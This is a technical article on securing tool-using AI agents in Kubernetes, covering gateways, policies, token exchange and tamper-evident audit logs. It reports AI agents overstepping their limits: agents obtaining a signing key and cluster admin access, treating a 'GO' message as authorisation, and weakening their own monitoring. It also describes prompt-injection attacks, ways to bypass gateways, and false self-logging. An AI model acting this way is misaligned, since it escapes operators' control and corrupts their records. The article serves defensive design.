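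Current versions of the router have three authentication modes. `allow-all` checks nothing, `tokenreview` checks Kubernetes tokens, and `scoped-token` accepts a narrower kind of token and rejects requests that select a sandbox by IP address. Agent Sandbox also lets programs inside the cluster connect to a sandbox directly, which bypasses the router's checks in every mode. An operator who allows direct connections needs a network policy that admits only trusted callers, and should preferably require a token on sandboxd as well.

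### A genuine identity and a hijacked agent

If an attacker plants a log line that leads the checkout agent to scale a service to zero, the request still comes with the right certificate, from the right pod, on the right node. It passes every authentication check because the agent really did make the call. As Cloudflare writes, "we can't fully trust the workload."

Better attestation does little to detect a hijacked agent. SPIRE can check which container image a program came from, which would expose an impostor running different code. But a hijacked agent still runs the approved image. The hijacking changes the text in the model's context, which neither the kernel nor the kubelet inspects.

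Short lifetimes help against stolen credentials, but not against an attacker who still controls the agent, because the kubelet or SPIRE will keep renewing the agent's credentials. Authentication also fails if an attacker obtains a signing key, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service's key, because credentials forged with that key have valid signatures.

Authentication lets an operator reliably identify the agent that made a call. If each agent has its own service account, the operator can cut off a hijacked agent and leave the rest running. With a shared key, the only quick way to stop the hijacked agent is to lock out every agent that uses the key.

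## Authorisation: deciding whether each call is allowed

Even after a tool server has verified that the checkout agent is calling, something still has to decide whether the agent may restart the checkout service. Authorising a call means deciding whether to allow it, given the calling program, the user it is working for, the tool, the arguments and the circumstances. A change in any of these can change the decision. An operator might let the agent restart the service for an on-call engineer but not for a trainee, or allow the first restart within ten minutes but not the fifth.

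In *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), the inputs to each decision include the caller's identity and role, the tool, its arguments, any target such as a web address, and counts of recent calls. With these counts, a policy can limit a role to three calls a minute or treat three identical calls in five minutes as a loop.

### Deciding and enforcing

A policy decision point decides whether to allow a call, and a policy enforcement point blocks the call if it is refused. In Podala Narasimha's design, the enforcement point is agentgateway, an open-source gateway. It sends the details of each call to a policy engine, a program that evaluates rules and returns a decision. He suggests Open Policy Agent (OPA), whose rules are written in Rego, or Cedar, the policy language behind an Amazon service.

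This split lets several gateways share one set of rules, but a decision has no effect unless something enforces it. By default, the gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) only returns a decision, and the agent's own program makes the call. A hijacked program could ignore the decision if it had its own credentials and a route to the tool. In a much safer optional mode, the gateway forwards the call itself and fetches the credentials only after allowing it.

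*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compares six places to enforce decisions, from a guard next to the model to the service that holds the data. A guard near the model has the most information about the task, but an agent can bypass it by calling a tool some other way. The service is much harder to bypass, but it often receives only a credential, without any information about the task. The review therefore recommends using several layers.

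### Services, tools and arguments

Authorisation rules can be more or less detailed:

| What the rule controls | Example of software | Example of a rule | Can it stop an agent from scaling to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which service may connect | Istio | Only the gateway may connect to the Kubernetes tool server | No |
| Which tool the caller may use | agentgateway's built-in rules | The checkout agent may use the scaling tool | Only by blocking all scaling |
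| Which arguments the caller may use | OPA or Cedar | The agent may scale services in its own namespaces to one copy or more | Yes |

Istio's proxies enforce rules based on workload identities. These rules can also check details of HTTP requests, including the path, but an MCP server typically receives all its tool calls at a single path, such as `/mcp`, so the path doesn't show which tool the agent is calling.

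*Tool Authorization in Agentic Networking*, a Kubernetes proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, adds rules for individual tools. In its example, one service account may call `add` and `subtract` on a calculator server, and another may call only `subtract`. Without a rule, an agent can list a server's tools but not call them. The project warns against using this in production. It has not yet implemented rules based on user tokens, so its policies can be based on the agent's identity but not the user's.

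agentgateway's built-in rules can identify both. In agentgateway's *MCP authorization*, the rule `jwt.sub == "test-user" && mcp.tool.name == "add"` lets one particular user call `add`. The gateway also leaves forbidden tools out of the list that it gives the agent. An agent could still guess a hidden tool's name, but Learn Cloud Native (2026) explains that the gateway repeats the check on every call.

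These built-in rules cannot check a tool's arguments, because agentgateway makes them available only for logging after the call has finished. For example, the rules can't distinguish a request for six copies from a request for none. Checking arguments requires an extension or an external policy engine, such as OPA. According to agentgateway's *External authorization*, sending the request body to the engine is optional, and the default size limit is 8,192 bytes. If the operator leaves that option off, the engine doesn't receive the arguments.

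Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* describes a similar distinction in Google's gateway, with one type of policy for request headers and another for content.

Argument rules also depend on how each tool works. A rule might check that the `namespace` argument is the agent's own namespace, but the tool might also accept a free-text query that could name a different one. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends checking the inputs of every call against a defined format, expected ranges and the intended context.

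### The confused deputy and token exchange

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else. *Authorization Architectures* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a planted request for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential, so it correctly authenticates its caller and pays. It has no way to detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

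Podala Narasimha's remedy is OAuth token exchange, a published standard for trading one token for another. Suppose Alice asks the checkout agent for a restart:

1. The gateway identifies Alice by her token and the agent by its workload identity.
2. The gateway exchanges Alice's token for a narrower one that names her in the field `sub` (subject) and the agent in the field `act` (actor).
3. The tool server reads both names and allows only what both Alice and the agent may do.

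If the agent may restart services in staging and production but Alice may do so only in staging, the agent can restart only staging services on her behalf. If it called with only its own credential, it could also restart production services for her.

The exchange also fits the rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject tokens that were not issued for it and forbids it to pass a client's token on to another service, so a tool server that calls GitHub needs a separate token for GitHub. But authorisation as a whole is optional in MCP. The NSA reports that many implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often don't distinguish permission to read from permission to delete.

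The user's identity has to come from something the agent can't change. If an agent serves both Alice and Bob and reports which of them is asking, an attacker who hijacks it can make it name whoever has more permissions. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* therefore never relies on the agent program to identify the current user.

Token exchange doesn't prevent a harmful action that both the user and the agent are allowed to take. In the invoice example, the planted request succeeds if the user and the finance agent are both allowed to make payments. Preventing this requires a token limited to the task of reading invoices, but ordinary OAuth permissions such as `email.send` don't specify a task or a recipient.

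For the Kubernetes API, Podala Narasimha suggests user impersonation instead. The agent's request specifies Alice as the user, and the API server applies her RBAC permissions. He would restrict which users an agent may impersonate, but impersonation is still weaker than token exchange. Once the API server has checked that the agent may impersonate Alice, it ignores the agent's own permissions, so the agent can do anything Alice can.

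Impersonation also conflicts with his admission policy against scaling to zero. The policy as printed covers only service accounts in the `agents` namespace. After impersonation, the API server treats Alice as the caller, so the policy would not apply to the request. To use both impersonation and the policy, an operator needs a version that also covers the impersonated users.

### Calls between agents

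Agents can also delegate work to other agents, for example through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Each agent in the chain should get less authority than the one before. If the checkout agent asks another agent to summarise some logs, the second agent needs permission to read them but not to restart anything.

Macaroons are tokens that a holder can restrict further before passing them on. For example, the checkout agent could limit its token to one tool and the next ten minutes. *Authorization Architectures* also describes newer tokens designed for chains of agents, but calls them early proposals that depend on tool servers adopting them. Podala Narasimha says there is still no standard for carrying a user's identity through such a chain, and Kube Agentic Networking leaves rules between agents for later. In the meantime, CNOE, an open-source community for building internal software platforms,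 notes that agentgateway's rules can use the delegation fields in a token.

A message from another agent should not count as permission. The NSA warns that one agent's output can become the next agent's instructions, and something close to this happened when one of OpenAI's agents took "GO" on a message board as authorisation. If the receiving agent's authority had depended on a token that a gateway checked, the message could still have influenced the model but would not have given the agent new permissions.

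### From an alert to a restart

Podala Narasimha traces one request through his whole design. It uses the separate reader and planner that he adapts from CaMeL.

1. **Alert.** A monitoring system reports errors in the checkout service, in the namespace `prod-payments`. The alert carries a service identity, and the planner receives the task.
2. **Log reading.** The planner asks the reader to summarise recent logs and metrics. The gateway checks that the reader may use the read-only tools in `prod-payments`. The reader returns its summary as quoted data.
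3. **Proposed restart.** The planner asks for a restart. The policy engine finds a disruptive tool and a namespace that starts with `prod-`, so the gateway suspends the call.
4. **Approval.** An on-call engineer approves the exact call. The approval contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool and its arguments, so the agent can't reuse it for another action. It also expires.
5. **Execution.** The gateway forwards the call with an exchanged token, and the Kubernetes tool server sends the change to the API server. The API server checks it against RBAC and the admission policy.

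Each step also adds to a trace that links the alert to the final change.

The summary in the second step is a weak point. A planted log line could still affect what the reader writes, and labelling the summary as quoted data doesn't guarantee the planner will treat it as data. But a misleading summary can at most lead the planner to propose a bad restart, which the engineer can refuse.

Podala Narasimha doesn't specify whether the token exchanged in the fifth step carries the alert's authority or the engineer's. An alert comes from a monitoring system, so there is no user whose token the gateway could exchange. If the token carries the engineer's authority, each approval lends the agent some of that person's permissions. A monitoring account with few permissions of its own would be safer, but someone would have to give it the right to restart services.

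### A policy that disagrees with its table

Podala Narasimha publishes the OPA policy behind these decisions, along with a table of how much autonomy agents should have in each environment. The two disagree about development namespaces:

| Action in a development namespace | Autonomy table | Published policies |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Automatic | Allowed in the agent's own namespaces |
| Propose a change for review | Automatic | Allowed for approved repositories |
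| Restart a service | Automatic | Denied |
| Delete a Deployment | After approval | Denied |

The OPA policy denies anything that no rule allows, and its only rule for restarts requires a namespace that starts with `prod-`. As printed, the policy therefore lets an agent restart a production service with approval but not a test service. It also blocks restarts in staging, although the table allows them and notifies someone.

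No rule in the OPA policy allows deletions either, and the separate admission policy rejects any attempt by an agent's account to delete a Deployment in any namespace, even if an engineer has approved it.

These errors are on the safe side, and Podala Narasimha describes his policies as illustrative. But a careless correction could be more dangerous than the original. If an operator allowed automatic restarts in every namespace whose name does not start with `prod-`, a production namespace called `payments` would lose its protection. Listing the development namespaces by name would avoid this.

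The printed policy also never reads the user's identity, although the gateway sends it. It would return the same decision for Alice and a trainee, so only the tool server's check of the exchanged token protects against the confused deputy.

### Whether every action passes a check

Complete mediation means that a system checks every action and allows none to bypass the check. Podala Narasimha includes this among his principles, requiring everything an agent does to pass through the gateway or the API server.

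The gateway can't ensure this alone. In his design, network rules let the agent's pod reach only DNS, the gateway and the model provider. If those rules fail, perhaps because of a wrong label or a plugin that ignores them, the agent may be able to call a tool server directly. The tool server would then use its own credentials for a call that the gateway never checked. Operators can guard against this with a second rule, in the network or the mesh, that lets tool servers accept connections only from the gateway.

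Even when the network rules work, the gateway checks only the tool calls themselves. It can allow a request to run a script, but it doesn't check each action the script takes. That is acceptable if the sandbox has no credentials and no network access, but much less so if it has either. Data can also leave through DNS lookups and requests to the model provider, neither of which has to pass through the gateway in his design.

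Complete mediation also makes the gateway one of the parts that must work correctly. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, describes three flaws in which the policy's view of a request differed from what the gateway sent on:

- Arguments could change parts of a web request that they were not supposed to affect. Researchers found this problem in four different gateways. NVD's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026) records it for agentgateway.
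- A policy could receive only the beginning of a long request, while the gateway forwarded all of it.
- The gateway could apply one route's policy to a connection that belonged to another route.

agentgateway's developers have fixed all three. The policies themselves could have been perfectly correct in each case, so reviewing them would not have revealed the problem. *ETDI* (2025) similarly counts the policy engine and its policies among the parts that have to be trusted, and calls for secure distribution of the policies.

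According to agentgateway's *HTTP authorization*, the gateway allows every request if there are no policies. Guan points out that a deny rule blocks nothing if the gateway can't evaluate it. For a check that must not fail open, agentgateway's documentation recommends a rule that states what to allow or require.

If the gateway wrongly forwards a harmful change to the cluster, the API server can still reject it through RBAC or admission policies. A tool that sends email has no such second check unless the email service has its own rules.

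### Delays and outages

Checking every call adds a delay, which Uchibeke (2026) measured in *Before the Tool Call* at a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 decisions. At that rate, a task with 40 tool calls would take about two seconds longer, which is little compared with the time agents spend waiting for the model. Podala Narasimha has not measured the delay in his design.

Uchibeke also invited people to attack agents for a $5,000 prize. Attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive one. This is good evidence that rules can stop an attack even when the model has been manipulated. However, a policy that blocked every call would also stop every attack, so the result needs to be read alongside how much useful work the agents could still do.

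A gateway can save time by caching decisions, but it can then apply the wrong one. According to agentgateway, the cache has to distinguish requests by everything the policy depends on. If the policy depends on the user but the cache ignores it, Bob can receive a decision made for Alice. A cached decision can also remain in use after permissions change.

If the policy engine doesn't respond, the gateway can fail closed and block the call, or fail open and allow it. CNOE's *Feature Specification* (2026) describes a gateway that failed closed and blocked calls to healthy tools. When an agent started, it contacted all its tool servers at once, and each request needed a check. The checks took 75 to 150 milliseconds or more and queued behind each other, but the gateway waited only 200 milliseconds. It blocked the requests whose checks hadn't finished by then, and users saw warnings that the tools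 were unavailable.

CNOE proposed raising the limit to ten seconds and retrying temporary failures, while still failing closed. Its specification also forbids the agent from retrying a genuine refusal until it succeeds. agentgateway's current default is two seconds.

An operator in a hurry might have switched to failing open instead, which lets calls through when the policy engine doesn't respond. In Envoy, the proxy that Istio uses, the setting is `failure_mode_allow`, and Envoy's *External Authorization* lists a counter for the requests it lets through. An attacker could then bypass the policy by overloading the engine, so failing open is hard to justify for tools that change anything.

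Failing closed can leave an agent that repairs clusters unable to act just when it is needed, because the same outage may take down both the checkout service and the policy engine. Engineers therefore need their own way to make repairs that doesn't depend on the gateway.

### What an approval can cover

A person who is shown only a choice to allow or refuse an action has little basis for deciding. In Podala Narasimha's design, the engineer sees the reasons, arguments and preview. *Authorization Architectures* proposes also showing which sources influenced the request, and letting the person narrow the request or edit its arguments.

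The hash ensures that the agent performs the action the engineer approved, but it doesn't cover the state of the cluster. A restart that was harmless at 14:00 could cause an outage at 14:10 if another copy of the service has since failed. Setting a short expiry time and repeating the preview just before the call both reduce this risk.

To limit approval fatigue, Podala Narasimha lets agents read and propose changes freely, and requires approval only for direct changes to production. Someone must still review each proposed change, so this moves part of the work instead of removing it. He suggests estimating the burden by counting and timing the approvals for each incident, but he has not yet done so.

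A tool can also change after it has been approved, as in a rug pull. To detect this, Podala Narasimha's gateway stores a hash of each tool's description and quarantines the server if the description changes. The gateway's check does not detect a change in what the tool does if the description stays the same.

### Permitted calls that are harmful together

A policy that checks each call separately can allow an agent to read a confidential file and then leak it by email, because each call is permitted on its own. Combining harmless sources can also reveal something private. For example, an assistant with access to a person's calendar, location and contacts might work out a relationship that none of them reveals alone.

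One defence is information flow control, which labels data by its source and restricts where it may go. After the agent reads the confidential file, the system could block email to outside addresses for the rest of the session. This would stop the leak but might also block an unrelated email the user wanted to send. *Authorization Architectures* treats limits on combined access as one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

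A sequence of permitted calls can do damage inside a cluster too. Suppose a policy prevents an agent from removing more than half of a service's copies at once. The agent can still go from 16 copies to 8, 4, 2 and then 1, because each step complies with the rule. Podala Narasimha's design gives each agent a budget for changes within a period. With a budget of two changes an hour, the agent would have to stop at four copies. His design also stops the agent and calls in a person after repeated failed repairs, repeated refusals, or a change that doesn't improve the original problem.

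To enforce such a budget, the gateway has to keep a count and share it between all its running copies, or an agent could use the full budget at each one. The printed OPA policy uses no counts, so another part of the system has to enforce the budget. An hourly budget would also not stop an agent that halves the number of copies of a service once a day. Stopping that requires counting over a longer period or setting a fixed minimum number of copies for each service.

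## Records: what is logged and what makes a log immutable

If the checkout service fails an hour after an agent restarted it, an engineer will want to know who asked for the restart, what the agent did, and whether anyone has edited the evidence since. Vendors often describe a log as "immutable" as though that settled all of this, but a useful record needs four separate properties:

- A complete record contains every relevant action.
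- An attributable record links each action to the program that took it and the person it was working for.
- A tamper-evident record lets a reader detect that someone has altered or removed an entry.
- A record protected from deletion still exists when someone needs it.

A log can have some of these properties without the others. For example, locked storage can preserve an entry that names the wrong agent, and a log with perfect cryptography can still be lost with the disk that stores it.

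### The Kubernetes audit log

According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, audit records begin inside the API server. It can generate an event at four stages of a request:

- `RequestReceived`, before the API server processes the request;
- `ResponseStarted`, when a long-running request, such as one that watches for changes, begins to return data;
- `ResponseComplete`, when the API server has sent the whole response;
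- `Panic`, when the API server hits an internal crash.

An audit policy sets how much detail each event contains. `None` records nothing. `Metadata` records who made the request, when, and which operation and object it concerned. `Request` adds the request body, and `RequestResponse` also adds the response body.

The API server applies the first rule that matches a request. The default level is `None`, according to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, so a request that matches no rule is not logged. Without a policy file, the API server logs nothing.

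Kubernetes publishes an example audit policy that records the content of some requests but only the metadata of most others, including those that change Deployments. If an agent changed the number of copies of the checkout service, the log would show that an account had made a change, but not whether it had asked for six copies or none. An operator who wants the number has to add a rule for Deployments at the `Request` level. The example also ignores requests for the list of object types the cluster offers, so a script that explored the cluster with a stolen token could leave no record of its first steps.

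Events that the policy covers can still be lost. The API server can write them to a file or send them to a remote service through a webhook. By default, the webhook buffers up to 10,000 events and drops events when the buffer overflows. It sends an average of at most ten batches a second of up to 400 events each, or 4,000 events a second. If a flood of requests produced 6,000 events a second, the buffer would fill in about five seconds.

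A stricter mode, `blocking-strict`, makes the API server refuse a request if it fails to log the request's arrival. A fault in the logging system can then stop the whole cluster from accepting changes. The example policy skips the `RequestReceived` stage, so an operator who used it with `blocking-strict` would probably lose the stricter mode's protection.

The audit log contains only requests to the API server. When SpreadsheetAnalyst's calling program claims a sandbox, the API server handles the request and can record it. The program then sends its script to the executor without going through the API server, so the log never contains the script. It also doesn't include calls to GitHub, an email service or the model provider.

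Audit logs also may not show who initiated a request. In Podala Narasimha's design, a tool server restarts the checkout service, so the audit event names the tool server's account, not the agent or engineer behind the request. Podala Narasimha says that if the caller uses impersonation instead, the audit log records both the caller and the identity it impersonates.

### What other records add

Other components see different parts of the same task:

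| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes audit log | Which account changed which object in the cluster | Calls that don't go to the API server |
| Gateway decisions | The agent, user, tool, arguments and decision | Calls that bypass the gateway, and what the tool did afterwards |
| Mesh access log | Which workload connected to which, when, and how much data they exchanged | Usually the tool and its arguments |
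| Events inside the executor | Programs started, files opened and connections attempted | Who asked for the task, and why |

A mesh access log is useful for finding unexpected connections, such as one from an agent directly to a tool server. It records little about what happened over an expected connection, because MCP tool calls usually share one URL path. In Istio's ambient mode, the log doesn't include even that path unless the operator adds the optional HTTP proxy.

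### Following one call with a trace identifier

These records are hard to combine by time alone, because several agents may be working at once and clocks on different machines differ. To link the records, each component includes a trace identifier, a random value that it passes on with the request. Each component's record of its step is called a span, and the spans with the same identifier form a trace.

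For the checkout restart, the trace might develop like this:

1. An alert arrives at 14:02, and the system that receives it creates the identifier `7f3a`.
2. The planner asks the model what to do. A span records which model it used and how long the call took.
3. The planner proposes a restart. The gateway records the tool, the arguments and its decision to wait for approval, all under `7f3a`.
4. An engineer approves the call, and the gateway adds the engineer's name and the hash of the approved action.
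5. The gateway forwards the call and the identifier to the tool server, which sends the change to the API server.
6. The API server writes an audit event with an ID of its own and returns that ID in its response. The tool server stores the ID in its span, so a search for `7f3a` leads to the audit event.

Podala Narasimha doesn't explain how to connect the trace to the audit event, but storing the audit ID, as in the last step, is one way to do it.

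The link breaks if any component fails to pass on the identifier. A hijacked agent could also attach the identifier from someone else's task, so the gateway should create the identifier or check that it belongs to the agent's session. Many tracing systems keep only a sample of traces to save money, which is fine for finding slow requests but not for keeping an audit record.

Agent Sandbox has had optional tracing in its Python client and controllers since version 0.1.1, so the same trace can show the tool call and the creation of an executor. The script's actions inside the executor need separate monitoring.

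A well-structured log is also easier to search. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a fixed format with separate fields for the proposed action, the policy decision, any human approval, what ran and what changed. Other fields record the sources the agent had read, its software versions and any agent that delegated the task. In one test, they looked for the policy check on a harmful action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice, because they planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and the ordinary log was much simpler than a mature audit system.

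This log format leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because it may contain private information and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. But a list of actions alone would not have shown that one of OpenAI's agents had recognised that attacking Hugging Face might be unauthorised.

### Monitoring inside gVisor and Kata

Strong isolation makes an executor harder to monitor, because Tetragon and other security tools that monitor the node's kernel can miss what a script does under gVisor or Kata.

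Kata Containers' *Ant Group's Cloud Workload Protection Platform (Ant CWPP)* says that the host cannot obtain process, network, file or system call events from inside a Kata container, and describes how the Chinese technology company Ant Group dealt with this. The claim is slightly too strong for network events, because a network plugin outside the container's virtual machine can still record the connections that leave it, though not which process opened them. Some commercial tools have the same gap. Microsoft's *Pod Sandboxing (preview) with Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* warns that Microsoft Defender for Containers cannot assess Kata pods.

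Ant Group's remedy is software on the node that loads small monitoring programs into the kernel of each virtual machine. The programs run through eBPF, a Linux feature that checks them for safety first. They report new processes, connections and file changes, and can block those that break a rule. A bad rule affects one virtual machine instead of every container on the node. But an attacker who takes over the guest kernel could presumably switch the monitoring off or feed it false events.

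gVisor takes a different approach. The Sentry can report every system call and other important events to a separate process outside the sandbox, according to gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring*. Voznika (2022), in *Threat Detection in gVisor*, gives the example of an attacker who takes over a web server, writes a script to its temporary folder and makes the file executable. A web server has no normal reason to do this, so the monitor raises an alert and can also kill the container.

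The same rule would cause constant false alarms for a coding agent, which makes files executable as part of its work. Rules for an executor must target actions that none of its tasks need, such as opening a service account token at its usual path.

gVisor's monitor runs outside the sandbox, but its information comes from inside. gVisor tells developers of monitors to assume that an attacker has taken over the Sentry, and never to trust what it sends. Each message includes a count of dropped messages, which helps the monitor notice gaps, but a compromised Sentry could falsify that count as well. The stream is therefore good evidence of what a script did before it broke into the Sentry, and poor evidence of what it did afterwards.

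Finding software to receive the stream has also become harder. Falco, a widely used open-source monitor, could not observe gVisor sandboxes until version 0.32.1 (InfoQ, *Open-Source Threat Detection Tool Falco Adds Support for Google gVisor*, 2022). Its developers later marked this support for removal because few people seemed to use it and gVisor didn't provide everything that Falco's events require. They removed it in version 0.44.0, released in May (Falco, 2026). Voznika's advice to combine the two doesn't work with current versions, and Falco won't start if its configuration contains the old gVisor settings. Operators have to write their own monitor or use another product, such as the one from the security company Upwind, which reads gVisor's events.

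### Separate accounts and write-once storage

An intruder who controls a cluster can usually reach the logs stored on it, and one with access to the control plane's machines could edit or delete an audit file there. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to Kubernetes clusters in July 2026.

The simplest defence is to send entries quickly to a separate account, where the cluster may add entries but not change or delete them. Kubernetes' audit webhook can send them, but by default it may hold events for up to 30 seconds, so an intruder who took over the API server could still suppress the latest ones.

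An administrator of the separate account could still delete the logs, by mistake or on purpose. Write-once storage prevents this by blocking any attempt to overwrite or delete a file until its retention period ends. Some services offer a looser mode, in which certain administrators can lift the lock early, and a strict mode, in which nobody can. The retention period has to be longer than an intrusion might go unnoticed. If an operator locks logs for 30 days and discovers an attack 60 days after it began, the lock on the earliest logs of the attack will already have expired.

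Write-once storage protects only the log entries that reach it. Someone who can change the audit policy can set the audit level for an agent's requests to `None`, and those requests will not be logged. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring applied to them, which is a good reason to keep log settings outside an agent's permissions.

### Hash chains

A hash chain shows whether someone has altered a log, even if it can't stop them. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing the data almost certainly changes the value, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find other data that produces the same one. In a chain, each hash also covers the hash before it:

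h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the entry at position i, H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose a log has three entries and someone alters the second. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| i | Original entry | Original h(i) | Entry after the change | Recomputed h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the checkout logs | `4c1` | Same | `4c1` |
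| 2 | Agent scales checkout to 0 | `9e7` | Agent scales checkout to 6 | `52b` |
| 3 | Engineer restores checkout | `d08` | Same | `7fa` |

An auditor who recomputes the second hash gets `52b`, but the log contains `9e7`, so the change is obvious. If the attacker replaces `9e7` with `52b`, the third hash comes out as `7fa`, which doesn't match the stored `d08`.

But the attacker can replace `d08` as well, because computing a hash requires no secret. The log then passes every check that uses only its own contents. To detect the change, the auditor needs a copy of `d08` stored somewhere the log's owner cannot rewrite. That one copy is enough to check all three entries, because the hash depends on all of them. It also lets the auditor detect whether someone has removed the third entry, which would otherwise leave a valid log of two entries.

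The gateway in *aiAuthZ* chains its decisions in this way and lets the operator copy the newest hash to locked storage or a public log. Each copy protects only the entries made before it, so the operator has to keep copying new hashes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain by altering or deleting events at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. The chain alone caught nine of the ten alterations and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last event because, in their format, an event's hash appears only in the next event. They caught those changes too when they grouped events into batches and stored a hash of each event when its batch closed. This result assumes that the attacker doesn't tamper with the stored hashes.

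The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record each event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. That delay hardly matters when a tool call takes a tenth of a second or more.

### Merkle trees and transparency logs

An auditor checking an old entry against the newest hash in a chain needs every entry that came after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each entry, then hashing the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a, b), H(c, d)).

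To show an auditor the third entry without revealing the others, the engineer provides that entry and the hashes d and H(a, b). The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines it with the other two hashes and compares the result with the published root. Doubling the size of the log adds only one more hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach showing that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes about 3 KB.

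Crosby and Wallach also designed the history tree, a Merkle tree to which the owner can only add entries. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) explains that a history tree can prove that one version of a log extends another. An auditor who saved yesterday's root can therefore check that today's log still contains everything from yesterday, without downloading the whole log.

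A transparency log makes such proofs available to outsiders. The best-known example records the certificates that prove the identity of websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, aims to let anyone notice a suspicious certificate and audit the logs. An organisation could record its agents' actions in the same way, though it would normally publish only hashes, because the actions may be confidential.

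A dishonest owner could still keep two versions of a log, one in which the agent scaled checkout to zero and one in which it didn't, and show them to different people. Each version would pass its own checks. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the standard, acknowledges this problem. To guard against it, readers have to compare the roots they received or get the root from a source that shows everyone the same one.

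Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a public blockchain for this reason. In their test, comparison with the published roots caught all ten attempts to keep two versions of a log, and no other configuration caught any. They estimate that publishing a root after every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event a second, an attacker would have at most about 100 seconds to alter an event before the next root covered it.

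Most operators don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit, and suggest a blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on anyone to trust. The blockchain holds only the log's root hash, so if the owner loses the entries, the hash proves that a log existed but not what it contained.

### An intact record of something false

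None of these methods checks whether an entry was true when it was written. If a hijacked agent writes its own log, it can scale the checkout service to zero and record a routine restart, and a hash chain will protect that false entry like any other.

Entries from the gateway or the API server are more reliable than the agent's own because the agent doesn't write them. They can still record the wrong party if two agents share an account or an attacker has forged a credential. Once an attacker fully controls the machine that writes the log, new entries can't be trusted, and the chain protects only the older ones.

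A chain can reveal that a logged entry was altered or deleted, but not that an action was never logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running, so that an operator couldn't secretly disable the logging, but they have not built this.

Operators can find some missing records by comparing logs from independent components. In Podala Narasimha's design, every change that a tool server makes to the cluster should have a matching decision in the gateway's log. A change without one suggests something bypassed the gateway. An approved call without a matching audit event may mean the API server dropped the event or the call failed. This comparison works only for actions that both components can observe, so it can't show what a script did inside its executor.

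A receipt held by someone else can also expose a missing log entry, because every valid receipt should have a matching entry. *aiAuthZ* issues a signed QR code as a receipt for each user message it accepts. In its tests, 94% of the codes remained readable and valid after treatments such as compression and screenshots. But the same secret key creates and checks receipts, so a gateway owner could forge one, and a receipt would not settle a dispute between the owner and an outsider.

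### Secrets and personal data

A detailed log can end up containing the data that the other controls protect. Kubernetes' example policy records changes to secrets only at the `Metadata` level, and places this rule above a broader one that records the content of many other requests. Kubernetes applies the first rule that matches a request, so moving the broader rule to the top would copy new passwords into the log.

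Gateway logs have a similar problem, since a tool's arguments may include a customer's address or a password that someone pasted into a request. Removing such data before the agent reads it, as Podala Narasimha's tools do with logs, also keeps it out of the trace. But if every customer number becomes "redacted", an investigator can't tell whether the agent opened one customer's file or a thousand. Replacing each number with its own consistent code would preserve that information.

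Operators may have a duty to keep records and a duty to delete some of what is in them. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic event recording for high-risk AI systems, though it doesn't require cryptographic protection for the records. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right in many cases to have their personal data erased. If an operator has locked a log for a year and it contains a person's messages, nobody can remove them until the year is over, even if that person asks.

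One published solution is to encrypt the sensitive content and keep it outside the chain, which contains only its hash. To erase the content, *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted text and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies because it never contained the encrypted text. If locked storage holds another copy of that text, the operator also has to destroy the key.

Destroying the right key can be difficult. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each event's key from a key for its batch, and each batch key from a master secret. Deleting an event's key therefore achieves nothing while the batch key exists, and anyone with the master secret can compute the batch key again. A separate random key for each person would be easier to destroy without affecting anyone else's records.

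The hash that remains can also identify someone. If the erased content was only a phone number, a person with the log could hash every possible number until one matched. Adding a random value to the content before hashing, and later erasing both, prevents this. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. They say compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person.

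### Noticing in time

Even a perfect log is of limited use during an attack if nobody reads it until afterwards. In AISI's July 2026 test, unsanctioned activity continued for three days before an alert stopped it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends live monitoring, alerts and a way to halt an agent, as well as logging.

Podala Narasimha suggests comparing each agent's requests to the API server with its usual pattern and raising an alert for an operation it has never used, a new namespace or an unusual request rate. He also considers a sudden increase in refused calls at the gateway a strong sign of prompt injection. Both methods suit an agent with a narrow set of tasks, such as one that reads logs and occasionally restarts a service. A general research agent, whose tasks change every day, would trigger far more false alarms. An attacker who needs only one permitted call, made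 at an ordinary time, may not trigger an alert.

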